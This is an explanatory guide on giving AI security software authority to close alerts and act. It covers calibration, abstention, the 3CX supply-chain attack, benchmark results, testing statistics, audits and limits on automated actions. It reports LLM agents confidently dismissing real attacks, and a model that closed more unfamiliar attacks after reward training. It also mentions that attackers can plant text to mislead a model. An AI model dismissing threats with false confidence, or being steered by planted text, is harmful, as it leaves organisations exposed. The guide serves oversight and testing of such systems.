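| Confidence score | Verdicts | Correct verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 95% | 500 | 430 | 86% |
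| 99% | 200 | 176 | 88% |

This system is overconfident, and the problem is most serious when it reports 99% confidence. If the retailer let it close those alerts, the retailer would expect two mistakes in 200 verdicts and get 24. The errors at 60% confidence matter less, because a sensible retailer would check those verdicts anyway.

Overconfidence is a known weakness of language models. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies of the problem from 2017 onwards, and recent ones that question whether a model's stated confidence reliably leads to good decisions.

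Even a calibrated score can be useless. If 1% of alerts are attacks, software that labels every alert "harmless, 99%" is perfectly calibrated and never finds an attack. Calibration is also an average over many cases. Suppose a system scores 1,000 verdicts at 90% and gets 900 right. It could be right on 873 of 900 laptop verdicts but only 27 of 100 server verdicts, so the score needs a separate check on servers before anyone relies on it there.

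Agreement between several runs of the same model has a similar flaw. If none of the runs has access to the maintenance calendar, they may all return the same wrong verdict.

### Making a machine abstain

A system abstains when it gives no verdict. The usual method is the reject option, in which the developer uses past cases to choose the range of scores where the system abstains. In the table, even the highest-scoring group of verdicts is only 88% correct, so no cut-off would give the retailer verdicts that are 95% correct. Relabelling the 99% scores as 88% would make them accurate, but it wouldn't show which 24 verdicts are wrong.

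Language models also abstain when a prompt allows it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined this in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which had answered 63.7% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly when it couldn't decline. In 1,000 trials where it could, the model declined less often as its confidence rose, even though the prompt set no confidence threshold. Confidence predicted whether it declined about ten times as strongly as the alternatives, including question difficulty. These weren't security alerts, and newer models may behave differently. If the pattern carries over, a model will abstain when its confidence is low but still act on the confident mistakes that cause the damage.

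*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* separates model replies that call a question unanswerable for lack of information from those that decline in some other way. Security software should make the same distinction, because somebody needs to fetch any missing information, whereas a case that the machine can't judge even with all the information needs a better judge.

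As a third method, the retailer can forbid the software from giving a benign verdict on the payment server until it has read the change calendar and checked that the network log was arriving. If either step fails, the software has to abstain, however confident it is. Antipov asks for something similar, an investigator that hands over the original records along with a list of what it couldn't find out.

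Abstention that relies on scores tends to fail when conditions change, because the developer chose the cut-off using old cases. Suppose the retailer had 2,000 alerts last year about signed updates from known suppliers, and two were attacks. A score of "99.9% harmless" was accurate for those alerts. This year, criminals break into one supplier and send malware in its next update. The new alerts look the same as last year's, so the software gives them the same 99.9% score and doesn't abstain on any of them.

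Harmless changes can make the software abstain more often. If the retailer switches to a new remote-control tool, the software may abstain on every alert about it and fill the analyst's queue. The number of abstentions is therefore a poor measure of danger, since it can rise when nothing is wrong and stay flat during a new kind of attack.

### How true alerts about 3CX became false positives

Criminals did get into a supplier in this way. In March 2023, 3CX, which makes business telephone software, sent malware to customers in updates to its desktop application. Zetter Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* traces the attack to X_Trader, another company's trading program, which North Korean hackers had altered. A 3CX employee downloaded it to a personal computer in 2022. The hackers stole the employee's work credentials and used them to reach the servers where 3CX builds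 and signs its software.

The malicious updates therefore carried 3CX's valid digital signature. A signature shows that a file came from someone with the company's signing key and hasn't changed since. As BTW Media explains, it doesn't show that the machine that built the file was clean. The altered X_Trader installer also had a valid signature, according to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*.

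Sophos (2023), a security company, found that the altered component of the telephone application still did its ordinary job while also loading hidden code. The code then waited 7 to 28 days before it contacted the outside site that supplied the next stage. A customer who installed the update and watched its network traffic for a day would have seen nothing wrong.

Security products still flagged the hidden code as malicious because of how it ran in memory. The Stack's *What CISOs need to know about the "3CX" software supply chain attacks* (2023) dates the earliest known infection attempt to 8 March. Between 9 and 30 March, Palo Alto Networks software stopped the 3CX application from running such code at 127 customers, according to company researchers cited by ExtraHop. SentinelOne (2023) began to see a spike in detections on 22 March, and its product quarantined the installers by default.

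Most 3CX users who reported the alerts believed they were false, according to BlackBerry (2023). Sophos traces the first discussion of "potential false-positive" detections among users to 22 March. That day, a 3CX partner posted the details on the company's forum, including the finding that the application was injecting code into another process. At least one member of 3CX's support staff replied that the company had no control over antivirus software, so it was "not exactly our place to comment". The Stack reports no sign that this person had examined the file.

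The customers' belief was reasonable given what they knew: the program came from a trusted supplier, had a valid signature, and worked. False alarms were also common. According to Euro Security's *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software*, Microsoft's Defender wrongly flagged many harmless Zoom links that same week.

Blocking the application also disrupted customers' work. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) quotes a customer whose call centre could not make or receive calls for a day. The company's researchers needed almost a day to work out why their product had blocked a signed update, partly because thousands of legitimate programs load code in the same way. Some customers overrode the block. The company says these customers "learned painful lessons", but it names none of them and was promoting its product, so its account is better evidence of the pressure on customers than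 of the harm they suffered.

The verdict changed on 29 March, when staff at the security company CrowdStrike, who had seen unexpected activity from the application, took the installer apart and confirmed that it was malicious. Huntress (2023), another security company, heard at 11:40 that morning, US Eastern time, from a partner who had read the warning half an hour after it appeared online. 3CX says it received reports from a third party on 29 March. It told customers the next day, when the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also published an alert, *Supply Chain Attack Against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023).

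The forum post of 22 March shows that a warning had reached at least one 3CX employee a week earlier. It is unknown whether the warning reached anyone able to act on it. BTW Media cautions that private emails, support tickets and internal decisions aren't public, so the record doesn't support the claim that an executive knowingly ignored proof.

On 22 March the alert was ambiguous to customers, but more evidence would have settled it. Anyone with the right skills could have taken the file apart, and 3CX could have compared it with its own build records. Customers sensibly asked 3CX, which hadn't looked. Support staff could truthfully have confirmed that the update was genuine, but that might have made matters worse by making customers feel safer. The attack left all the reassuring facts intact, including the signature and the working telephones.

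BTW Media is only partly right that similar alerts from several organisations should have counted for more than one alert repeated, because a faulty detection rule also sets off the same alert at many customers at once, as happened with the Zoom links. Alerts about the same application from different makers' products were a stronger sign, because those products presumably detect threats in different ways. By 22 March at least two such products had flagged the application, but their alerts went to different customers, and probably few people saw both.

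Knowing that the threat was real didn't settle how to respond either. Huntress sent 2,783 reports of infected machines but chose not to isolate the machines automatically, because that could have cut off its customers' telephones. 3CX advised customers to remove the desktop application and use the version that runs in a web browser. A customer with the browser version ready could have left the block in place from the first alert while somebody examined the file, with little disruption even if the alert had been false.

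3CX later admitted that its handling of alerts "needed significant improvement". It opened a forum for them, which staff monitor day and night, and introduced three labels: under review, false positive and confirmed. None of these fits a case that nobody can resolve. In the forum thread *False positive EDR System Alert*, a customer was slow to send details because of a holiday, and staff marked the alert a false positive because no updates had arrived and they had seen no similar reports. The alert may well have been false, but the customer's silence isn't evidence of that, and the 3CX partner's alert in March 2023 might have received the same label.

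### A checklist for marking a case ambiguous

An investigator, human or machine, should answer these questions before giving a verdict, because people tend to defend a verdict once they have given it. A single "yes" marks the case as ambiguous. An ambiguous case doesn't always have to go to a person. The retailer's software should still isolate a laptop on ambiguous evidence, because isolating one by mistake does little harm.

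1. Write down the likeliest harmless explanation and the likeliest hostile one. Do all the records fit both about equally well?
2. Would a fact outside the records decide the case, such as an approved change or the owner's answer, and is it still unchecked?
3. Does the verdict rely on finding nothing in a log that may have been missing, incomplete or wrongly timed?
4. Does the case for "harmless" rest on things a successful attacker would leave intact, such as a valid signature, a correct password or a program that still works?
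5. Is the program, version or behaviour too new for anyone to have past cases with known outcomes?
6. Has a second, independent detector objected to the same thing without anyone having explained why?

For every "yes", the investigator should record what is missing, who could supply it and how long that would take. If nobody could supply it in time, the investigator should record that too, so the next person doesn't spend time looking for it.

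## Testing a machine's verdicts before and after it gets authority

An organisation that lets software close alerts needs to know what share of real attacks the software will wrongly dismiss. Published figures range from under 2% to 70%, so the organisation has to test the software on its own alerts before giving it authority, and keep testing afterwards.

### What published tests have found

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) shows the danger of letting a language model close security alerts. It simulates a company with 200 employees, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles the attacks. Detection software raised alerts, and a language model could close each one or leave it for an analyst. In the main test, the software detected 39 attacks. When either of two Google models judged the alerts, false positives fell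 by about 90%, from 33 a day to about three. But Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the detected attacks (31%), and a cheaper model did the same for 17 (44%), which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue.

Canale then used a fixed policy to limit which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only if it calls them benign with at least 90% confidence. In three simulations, the detection software found 127 attacks. The policy sent 102 of them to analysts whatever the model concluded, leaving 25 that depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 erased none of the 25. On three more simulations, generated after Canale had settled the design, it erased four of 23.

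The policy accounts for only part of the improvement. Canale had also improved the detection software, which now linked related accounts and devices and so raised several alerts about most attacks. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Without the confidence rule, the model would also have closed every alert for four other attacks.

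The complete system found only 14 of 81 attacks (17%) of types that Canale had kept aside while tuning the detection rules, compared with 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types used for tuning. The detection software missed the other 67, so the model didn't cause those failures.

An agent from Amazon Web Services missed far fewer attacks, 14 of 475 (2.9%), but escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 794 cases with known answers, made by replaying in cloud accounts variations of 129 patterns from real incidents. The agent missed under 1% of password-guessing attacks but 6% of those that exploited a misconfigured system. It escalated 17% of the harmless misconfiguration cases and 52% of the harmless cases about malicious files, where its only log didn't record what programs did on a machine. The rates by type imply about 100 needless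 escalations, so the figure of 85 may be too low.

In an October 2026 study of why such agents fail, Tsegai and colleagues gave the same 1,247 alerts to five agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model that is now old. Results varied widely, with the best design dismissing 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40%) and the worst dismissing 158 (70%). About a third of the wrong dismissals followed searches that returned nothing, so mistaking an empty search for reassurance explains only part of the failures. Most of the attacks were recognisable, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were caught by at least one design.

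The researchers' own design missed seven of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and escalated only 12 harmless alerts. One agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. In a smaller test, the first agent alone caught as many attacks as all three, though it raised more false alarms. Most of the gain in detection therefore seems to come from how the first agent searches and what it accepts as evidence.

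The best figures from daily operation are for an older kind of software. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at Sophos that learns from analysts' past decisions which alerts they would investigate. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Analysts kept checking a sample of the alerts it would have closed, and the team estimated from this that it wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation. The team treated the analysts' judgment as correct, so the estimate leaves out any attack that both the analysts and the software missed.

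### Why the results differ

| Test | Share of alerts that were attacks | Evidence available to the model | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale, model without the policy | 57% | The alert, up to 25 events behind it, and records about the people and devices involved | 31–44% |
| Begimher and colleagues | 60% | A log of activity in the cloud account, which the agent searched | 2.9% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, five designs | 18% | Security logs, which the agent searched | 40–70% |
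| Tsegai and colleagues, new design | 18% | The same logs | 3.1% |

The last two rows have the same model, alerts and logs, so a test result applies to the whole system, not the model alone. Changing the model matters just as much. When Tsegai and colleagues tried other models in their new design, one caught 93% of attacks and another of almost the same size caught 9%.

A model also needs the right evidence. In a test in *CT0* (2026), a model had to choose a quarter of the alert groups for people to review, but it saw little more than the name of each alert and a rough count of how often it occurred. It picked 6% of the groups that contained attacks. Choosing at random would have picked about 25%, and ranking the groups by count picked 42%. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, instead supplied a file of the relevant evidence with each alert. Across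 these alerts and a set of longer investigations, newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 did much better than older ones but still had a lot of room for improvement. An agent at work has to find that evidence itself, and many of the agents tested by Tsegai and colleagues failed to do so.

The tests also set different tasks. Canale's attacks could leave traces across several systems, while nearly all of those in the October study were website scans. All these tests also contain a far larger share of attacks than a real queue does. In the SIR-Bench cases, 84% of the alerts the agent escalated were attacks. Suppose the retailer used the same agent on 10,000 alerts, of which 100 were attacks. It would escalate about 97 attacks and 2,640 harmless alerts, so only 3.5% of the alerts it escalated would be attacks.

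### What the tests leave out

None of these tests shows how well software handles ambiguous cases. Begimher and colleagues made sure that every harmless case contained clear evidence that it was harmless, and they rejected simulated attacks that left too little evidence. Tsegai and colleagues found three attack alerts whose log entries matched those from harmless activity except for the time and a process number. Their new design missed all three. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but misses are to be expected when the records fit both explanations.

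The tests also don't compare software with people on the same cases. Begimher and colleagues say that experienced analysts usually detect 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of harmless alerts, but those figures come from other work done under time pressure. A fair comparison would include the alerts that people never open. Fuchs (2026) says in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. If a team opened half its alerts at random and recognised 90% of the attacks among them, it would find 45% of all attacks. Teams don't choose at random, so most teams probably do better, but software that misses 10% of attacks could still be an improvement.

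These results count every missed attack equally, whether it would have cost €500 or €1,000,000. Evidence from real operations is also scarce. Ndichu and colleagues classified only a small part of their 87 core studies as field evidence. Attackers can influence some of the text a model reads, so an organisation's tests should include attempts to mislead it.

### Replaying past cases

An organisation should first test the software on past alerts whose true outcomes are known. The software should receive only the records that existed at the time of each alert, and its verdicts should have no effect. The test will be too easy if the software can see the analyst's conclusion in the ticket, or a bad reputation that an internet address acquired later.

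The order of the cases also matters. Turcotte and colleagues always tested their system on newer alerts than those it had learned from, because mixing old and new alerts would have let it learn about future attacks. In one test they allowed for the 1 to 16 minutes analysts need to label an alert. Ndichu and colleagues also recommend reporting how performance declines over time.

The wording of a case can reveal the answer. Jajodia and colleagues took exercises from training websites and rewrote questions such as which address had scanned the network, so that the model first had to decide whether anyone had scanned it. They also renamed files and rephrased descriptions, because the solutions are public and a model might have memorised them.

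The organisation should set aside one set of test cases until the software's settings are final. Canale got a perfect result on 25 attacks but did not repeat it in fresh simulations. The organisation should also run each case several times, because a language model can give different verdicts on identical evidence. Begimher and colleagues averaged their benchmark results over ten runs.

Past cases include only attacks that somebody discovered, a bias that careful preparation can't remove. Staged attacks can fill part of the gap. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks to measure how well a security operations centre performs.

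The main result should be the number of attacks that people no longer see because the machine closed every alert about them. A count of closed alerts doesn't measure this. The security company Rapid7 (2025) advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate", but that figure covers only harmless alerts, so it doesn't measure missed attacks. The share of closed alerts that are harmless is hardly better, because when attacks are rare, even software that closes every alert scores close to 100%.

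Test results should report separately the cases on which the software abstains. Turcotte and colleagues compared their system with DeepCase, a research system that gave no score to 8,558 of 127,152 test alerts. About three quarters of the unscored alerts were attacks. DeepCase caught 67% of all the attacks, but 93% of those among the alerts it scored. The higher figure is useful only if people will examine every alert the software leaves unscored.

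The results also need splitting by type of attack, system affected and cost of a mistake. The new design of Tsegai and colleagues missed only seven of 225 attacks overall. It missed three of the 220 attacks that belonged to two common types, and four of the five others. An organisation that looked only at the overall miss rate might let the software close the kinds of alerts it classifies least accurately.

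### Running the software in shadow

Software runs in shadow when it judges live alerts while people still make every decision. This exposes it to conditions that a replay tends to leave out, such as late logs, broken connections and unannounced new tools. Analysts shouldn't see the software's verdicts during the trial, because they might adopt them and inflate the agreement between the two.

When the software and the first analyst disagree about an alert, either could be wrong. A senior analyst should investigate every such alert, gathering new evidence where possible, for example by calling the administrator. The senior analyst should also check some alerts that both called benign, because both can make the same mistake.

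Having one person work a case both with and without the software can distort the comparison. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, did this with eight real tickets at a university and report that an AI agent cut the time per ticket by about 40%. The agent saved 56% of the time on the four tickets they handled manually first, but only 4% on the four where they used the agent first. Familiarity with the ticket probably explains much of that difference. They measured time rather than missed attacks, but familiarity could affect verdicts too.

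The trial has to last long enough to include real attacks. If the retailer receives 100 alerts a day and one in 100 is an attack, it will see about 300 attacks in 300 days. A two-week trial would contain about 14, which might all be of one kind.

### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose the software judges 300 real attacks and misses none. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching all 300. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1%. For any test with no misses, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attacks.

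| Real attacks in the test | Attacks missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Only the attacks in a test show how often a model misses attacks, so a test with 10,000 harmless alerts and 25 attacks gives a much better estimate of false positives than of misses. In Canale's first result, the model erased none of 25 attacks, which was compatible with a rate as high as 11%. Across both sets it erased four of 48, or 8%, and a model with that rate would erase none of 25 attacks about one time in nine.

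Smaller tests provide almost no evidence of an agent's accuracy. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an AI agent achieved perfect detection on six synthetic alerts, four of which seem to have been attacks. An agent that missed half of all attacks would still catch all four one time in 16.

The arithmetic is also valid only if the attacks are independent of each other and resemble future ones. Three hundred variations on one break-in mostly test whether the software recognises that break-in. The 475 attacks in SIR-Bench come from at most 129 patterns, so they provide less evidence than 475 unrelated attacks would.

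### Why costly cases are the hardest to test

Suppose ten real attacks a year reach the retailer's laptops and ten reach its payment server. A miss costs €50,000 on a laptop and €1,000,000 on the server. With a miss rate of 1%, the expected loss is €5,000 a year for the laptops and €100,000 for the server. To bring the server's loss down to €5,000, the software would need a miss rate of 0.05%. Showing that it had reached that rate would take about 6,000 attacks without a miss, or 600 years of attacks on the server.

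In practice such attacks are rarer still, and the software will have changed long before there are enough of them for a test. Laptop results can't replace them, because the server has different users, logs and reasons for odd activity.

Staged attacks can add cases to the test, but they can't cover methods nobody thought of. Canale's drop from 88% to 17% suggests how much this gap can matter, although the drop came from the detection rules and not from the model.

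It is easier to test whether the software abstains when it lacks the evidence for a verdict. The retailer can take old payment-server alerts, remove the maintenance calendar or cut off the network log, and run the software again. If the missing record settled the original case, the software should abstain, and a confident benign verdict is a failure even if the activity was harmless. A few dozen such tests could give the retailer good reason to refuse the software authority over the server, but passing them wouldn't show that the software can be trusted with it.

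### Checking closed alerts permanently

Once the software is allowed to close alerts, people won't notice its mistakes unless they look for them. At Sophos, the system still sends analysts some of the alerts it would otherwise close. Turcotte and colleagues also keep automatically closed alerts out of the training data so that the system doesn't learn from its own verdicts.

A small random sample will usually miss rare errors. Suppose the retailer's software closes 100,000 alerts a year, ten of which are real attacks. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing any of them. If the sample contains none, the retailer can conclude only that the software probably closed fewer than 300 attacks.

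The retailer should therefore check more of the alerts where a mistake would be expensive. Sophos gives each category of alert an equal place in the sample so that common ones don't crowd out the rest. If 400 of the retailer's closed alerts concern the payment server, people can review all 400, plus 600 of the other 99,600. Suppose they find that the software closed three attacks on the server and none elsewhere. The sample of other alerts is still compatible with anything from none to about 500 attacks. Applying the 0.3% rate among reviewed alerts to all closed alerts would give 300 attacks, but that estimate would be wrong because people reviewed every server alert and only a small share of the others.

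Reviewers make mistakes too. If they mistake 1% of harmless alerts for attacks, a sample of 1,000 will produce about ten false discoveries, so a second person should check every alert they call an attack. Reviewers should also start from the original records, not the software's summary.

Whenever a real attack is discovered some other way, someone should check whether the software closed any alerts about it. This takes little effort and can reveal attacks that sampling would almost never catch. At Sophos, nearly every wrongly closed alert belonged to an event that also produced an alert the system kept open. People later reported the two exceptions, and both were traced to earlier alerts that analysts had labelled wrongly.

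Sampling closed alerts can't reveal activity that the detection rules no longer flag. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes judging a rule's alerts from narrowing the rule itself, which is permanent. The retailer should occasionally run the old version of a narrowed rule to see what the new version misses.

### When to widen or withdraw authority

Good results on one kind of alert justify authority over that kind only. Suppose the software has judged 300 varied laptop attacks without a miss, while the analyst misses 10%. The software's miss rate on laptop attacks is probably below 1%, so the retailer can let it close laptop alerts, provided the audits continue. If the software has also judged 12 payment-server attacks without a miss, its miss rate on those could still be as high as 22%. The retailer can't yet tell whether it is better than the analyst at judging them, so people should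 keep making those decisions.

The retailer should decide in advance which results will end the software's authority, because each miss will be tempting to explain away when it happens. For laptops, the retailer could withdraw authority after three misses in any set of 50 attacks. Software with a true miss rate of 1% would reach that limit in about 1% of sets, but software whose rate had risen to 10% would reach it in about 89%.

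The retailer should suspend automatic closure for the payment server after one confirmed miss, until somebody knows the cause. The same flaw may have closed other alerts, and waiting for two more misses could cost €2,000,000. The retailer should also suspend closure if a log that the software relies on stops arriving, even if nobody has found a missed attack.

The software should go back to replay and shadow running whenever it gets a new model, changed instructions or a new source of evidence. An update can make the software worse while appearing to improve it. Canale trained a small model further by rewarding correct verdicts, and in all six attempts the share of attack alerts of unfamiliar types that it closed rose, from 36% to between 43% and 86%. This may be because the rewards favoured closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. On the retailer's payment server,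 ignoring an alert is the cheapest choice only when that chance is below about 4.5%.

Withdrawing authority also requires people who can take the work back. If software closes 61% of alerts, as it did at Sophos, returning them all would give analysts about two and a half times as many alerts as they handle with the software running. An organisation that has cut its staff to match the smaller queue may be unable to switch the software off, even if audits show that it should. It should keep enough trained people to take back at least the kinds of alert where mistakes do the most harm, and have them practise.

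## Which actions a machine may take without asking

An organisation should grant security software authority separately for each action, however well the software did in tests, because the harm from a mistaken verdict depends on the action taken. Blocking one connection for 15 minutes does little harm, but deleting a file that every computer needs can stop a business.

### Good files judged to be malware

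On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a file of virus descriptions, numbered 5958. On computers running one version of Windows XP, its software then mistook svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs for its background services, for a virus. Malware often hides inside this process, as Krebs on Security (2010) noted that day, so the suspicion had some basis. The software quarantined the file, and the computers then restarted repeatedly, according to Marcho (2010), writing for Microsoft. The US government alert *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (US-CERT, 2010) called the result a denial-of-service condition, a term more often used for attacks that make a system unavailable.

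European offices were already at work when McAfee released the file at 6 a.m. Pacific time, the time given in its statement in Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*. Many companies distributed such updates with a central tool, which appears to have spread the bad file faster, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*. McAfee withdrew the file and issued a repair tool. Affected computers had lost their network connection, so the central tool couldn't fix them and staff had to take the repair tool to the machines. In ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*, the company warns users not to restart a computer before repairing it.

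A list of files that the software may never remove would have prevented this. Sending the update to a few hundred computers first would at least have limited it.

Microsoft made a milder mistake of the same kind on 13 January 2023. A rule in its Defender software stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. After an update, the rule also matched harmless files, and Defender deleted them. Most were shortcuts for opening programs. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, says the error affected only customers who had set the rule to block and had installed one of the faulty updates. AppRiver (2023), relaying Microsoft's notice, says the problem began at 8:51 UTC.

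Microsoft soon corrected the update, but the correction didn't restore the deleted shortcuts. The company published recovery scripts the next day and was still revising its instructions ten days after the error. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some users found the scripts troublesome and wrote their own. Defender should have kept a copy of everything it deleted.

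Microsoft's *Troubleshoot attack surface reduction rules* advises customers to try these rules in audit mode, which records what a rule would do without letting it act. This is sensible, but any test of an automatic action covers only the version tested. A customer who had tested the rule in December would have seen nothing wrong, because the faulty logic arrived in January.

Defender made another false identification in 2026, but this one was easier to reverse. After an update on 30 April, it flagged some of DigiCert's root certificates, which computers use to determine whose digital signatures to trust, as malware, and in some cases removed them. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that IT staff had to work out whether they were seeing a real compromise or a broken detection. DigiCert had misissued a few certificates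 in April, in what it describes as a separate event. DigiCert's own account, *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026), says that the corrected update should restore any certificate Defender had removed.

These cases differ from CrowdStrike's failure of July 2024, when its software crashed while processing its own faulty update and took down millions of Windows computers. The software hadn't misjudged a harmless file as a threat. Releasing updates in stages helps against both kinds of failure, but limiting what software may do after a verdict helps only when the verdict is wrong.

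### Accounts suspended by mistake

Suspending an account can be hard to undo even though it deletes nothing, as Railway found. The company runs programs and databases for about three million users and rents some of its computers from Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026, Google's automated systems wrongly suspended Railway's account during a sweep that covered many customers.

Google had detected a surge of abuse, mainly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026). InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) points out that Google gave no public reason for including Railway. A company that hosts strangers' programs could look like an abuser because of what a few customers run, but nobody has confirmed that this happened.

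Google restored access to Railway's account within 20 minutes of the first failures, yet the outage lasted about eight hours. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) explains that the disks, the computers and the network each needed separate recovery. Railway's machines outside Google kept running, but they depended on a service hosted at Google for information about where to send traffic. When their saved copies of that information expired, they became unreachable too. Customers couldn't download their backups because the dashboard was down.

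TechRadar learned that Google had warned affected users beforehand, but Khanduri and De Arkland say Google contacted no individual customers before the restriction. Google's published procedure includes a warning, a limited time to fix the problem and an answer to appeals within two business days. Either way, the missing check seems to have been a phone call to a customer that millions of other people depended on. Railway accepts responsibility for letting one supplier's action bring down its whole service.

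Railway had an account manager to call. The owner of SSLMate, a smaller customer, waited about 19 hours to regain full access after Google suspended the company's account and never learned why it was suspended, according to agwa.name's *Google Suspended SSLMate's Cloud Account Again*.

In November 2026, Google's anti-hijacking system wrongly disabled a developer's entire Google account. The developer got it back within a day, after millions of people had seen a post about it and a Google DeepMind employee had promised a fix (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). Most people have only the appeal form, so an organisation that estimates how long a mistake takes to undo should base the estimate on how long someone with no contacts would wait.

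Another developer complained that weekend that Google had frozen a payments account because of an attempt to buy fried chicken by phone. The freeze stopped the developer's advertising income, which in turn suspended earnings from a YouTube channel. The developer argued that Google should block only the service with a problem. Google says this is already its standard approach when someone misuses its AI tools, but its anti-hijacking system had disabled a whole account.

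Suppliers sometimes give their software a new power and use it immediately. Over a weekend in April 2025, Microsoft's login service locked out users after flagging their passwords as leaked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) traced one case through the audit log. A new Microsoft component appeared in the organisation's system at 05:00:42 on a Saturday, and at 05:01 it cancelled the account's existing logins. The day before, Microsoft had found that it was mistakenly recording some users' login tokens, but Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) treats the leaked-password warnings as probable false positives. Customers had no chance to decide whether to give the component this authority.

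None of the companies attributes its mistake to an AI agent, but vendors now sell agents with similar powers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes one that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own when its confidence is high. Because such an agent can be confident and wrong, buyers need limits on what it can do that don't depend on its confidence.

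### Scoring each action

The retailer should first list everything its software can do, including anything a supplier has switched on. It can then grade each action on three questions.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long would it take to undo a mistake? | Under 15 minutes | Up to a day, with manual repairs | Longer, or never |
| How much does the action touch? | One file, connection, device or ordinary account | One shop or team | Several shops, or something that other systems depend on |
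| How soon would a mistake cost more than €10,000? | Not within a day | Within a day | Within an hour |

The highest of the three grades should determine whether the software may act without asking. If all three are low, it may act alone. If the highest is medium, it may act for a limited time while it calls a person. If any grade is high, a person must approve the action. Averaging the grades would be a mistake, because a small reach doesn't make up for permanent damage.

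Isolating one laptop gets three low grades. Isolating the payment server during opening hours gets two high grades, one for how much it affects, since every shop depends on the server, and one for how quickly losses would follow.

The first question is how long it takes to restore the service, which can be far longer than it takes to reverse the command. Google reversed the Railway suspension in minutes, but that was only about 4% of the outage. The retailer can measure its own restoration time by isolating a spare server, reconnecting it and timing how long payments take to work again. It should also ask how long the repair would take if the mistake hit every machine at once. Repairing one laptop may take 15 minutes, but repairing 10,000 took 50 working days in the earlier example.

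An action gets a high grade if it removes the means of undoing it. McAfee's software quarantined svchost.exe, which is normally reversible, but the computer then lost the network connection through which a central tool could have restored the file. Isolating a device is safer if it can still receive commands from the security team.

Closing an alert would get three low grades, but people may never discover that an alert was wrongly closed. A machine's authority to close alerts should therefore depend on tests and audits rather than on these grades.

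### Protected systems and people

For some targets, a person should approve even actions that would otherwise be automatic. The retailer's list would include the payment server, the login system, the backups and the files that Windows needs to start. It should also include whatever these depend on, which is easy to overlook. For example, Railway had spread its databases and network connections widely, but all its traffic still relied on one service at Google.

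The list should include anyone whose lockout would make a mistake harder to repair, such as the administrator of the payment server and the analysts on call. If the software disables the administrator's account and the only other administrator is asleep, the retailer may have no one who can reverse the error. The list should also include anyone whose work protects other people's health or safety, such as a pharmacist.

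Intruders can exploit such a list. Malware often hides inside svchost.exe, so software that ignored everything about that file would give them a safe place. The retailer should protect the file from automatic action but still let the software raise alerts about it. Microsoft goes further in its advice for false positives, which is to exclude the affected files from the rule altogether.

Every entry also sends more decisions to people. If half the retailer's systems were on the list, the night analyst would be back to approving everything. Each entry should have a named owner who has to justify it every year, and the retailer should count the approval requests each entry causes.

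### A cap on automatic actions

A mistaken rule can do serious damage through individually harmless actions. In the 2010 incident, each computer quarantined only one file, so a per-computer limit on actions would not have helped. Any cap has to count actions across the whole organisation.

If a company with 10,000 laptops normally isolates one an hour, and the cases are independent, more than ten would occur in the same hour by chance about once in 11,000 years. The company could therefore cap automatic isolations at ten an hour with almost no effect on ordinary work. When the software reaches the cap, the cases almost certainly share a cause, such as a faulty rule or a spreading attack.

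If a faulty rule is the cause, the cap limits the damage to ten laptops and about €2,000. Without it, the same fault could isolate all 10,000 and cost about €51 million. But the cap also interrupts the right response to a real attack. When the software reaches the cap, it should phone someone who can raise it, and meanwhile keep using short blocks that end automatically.

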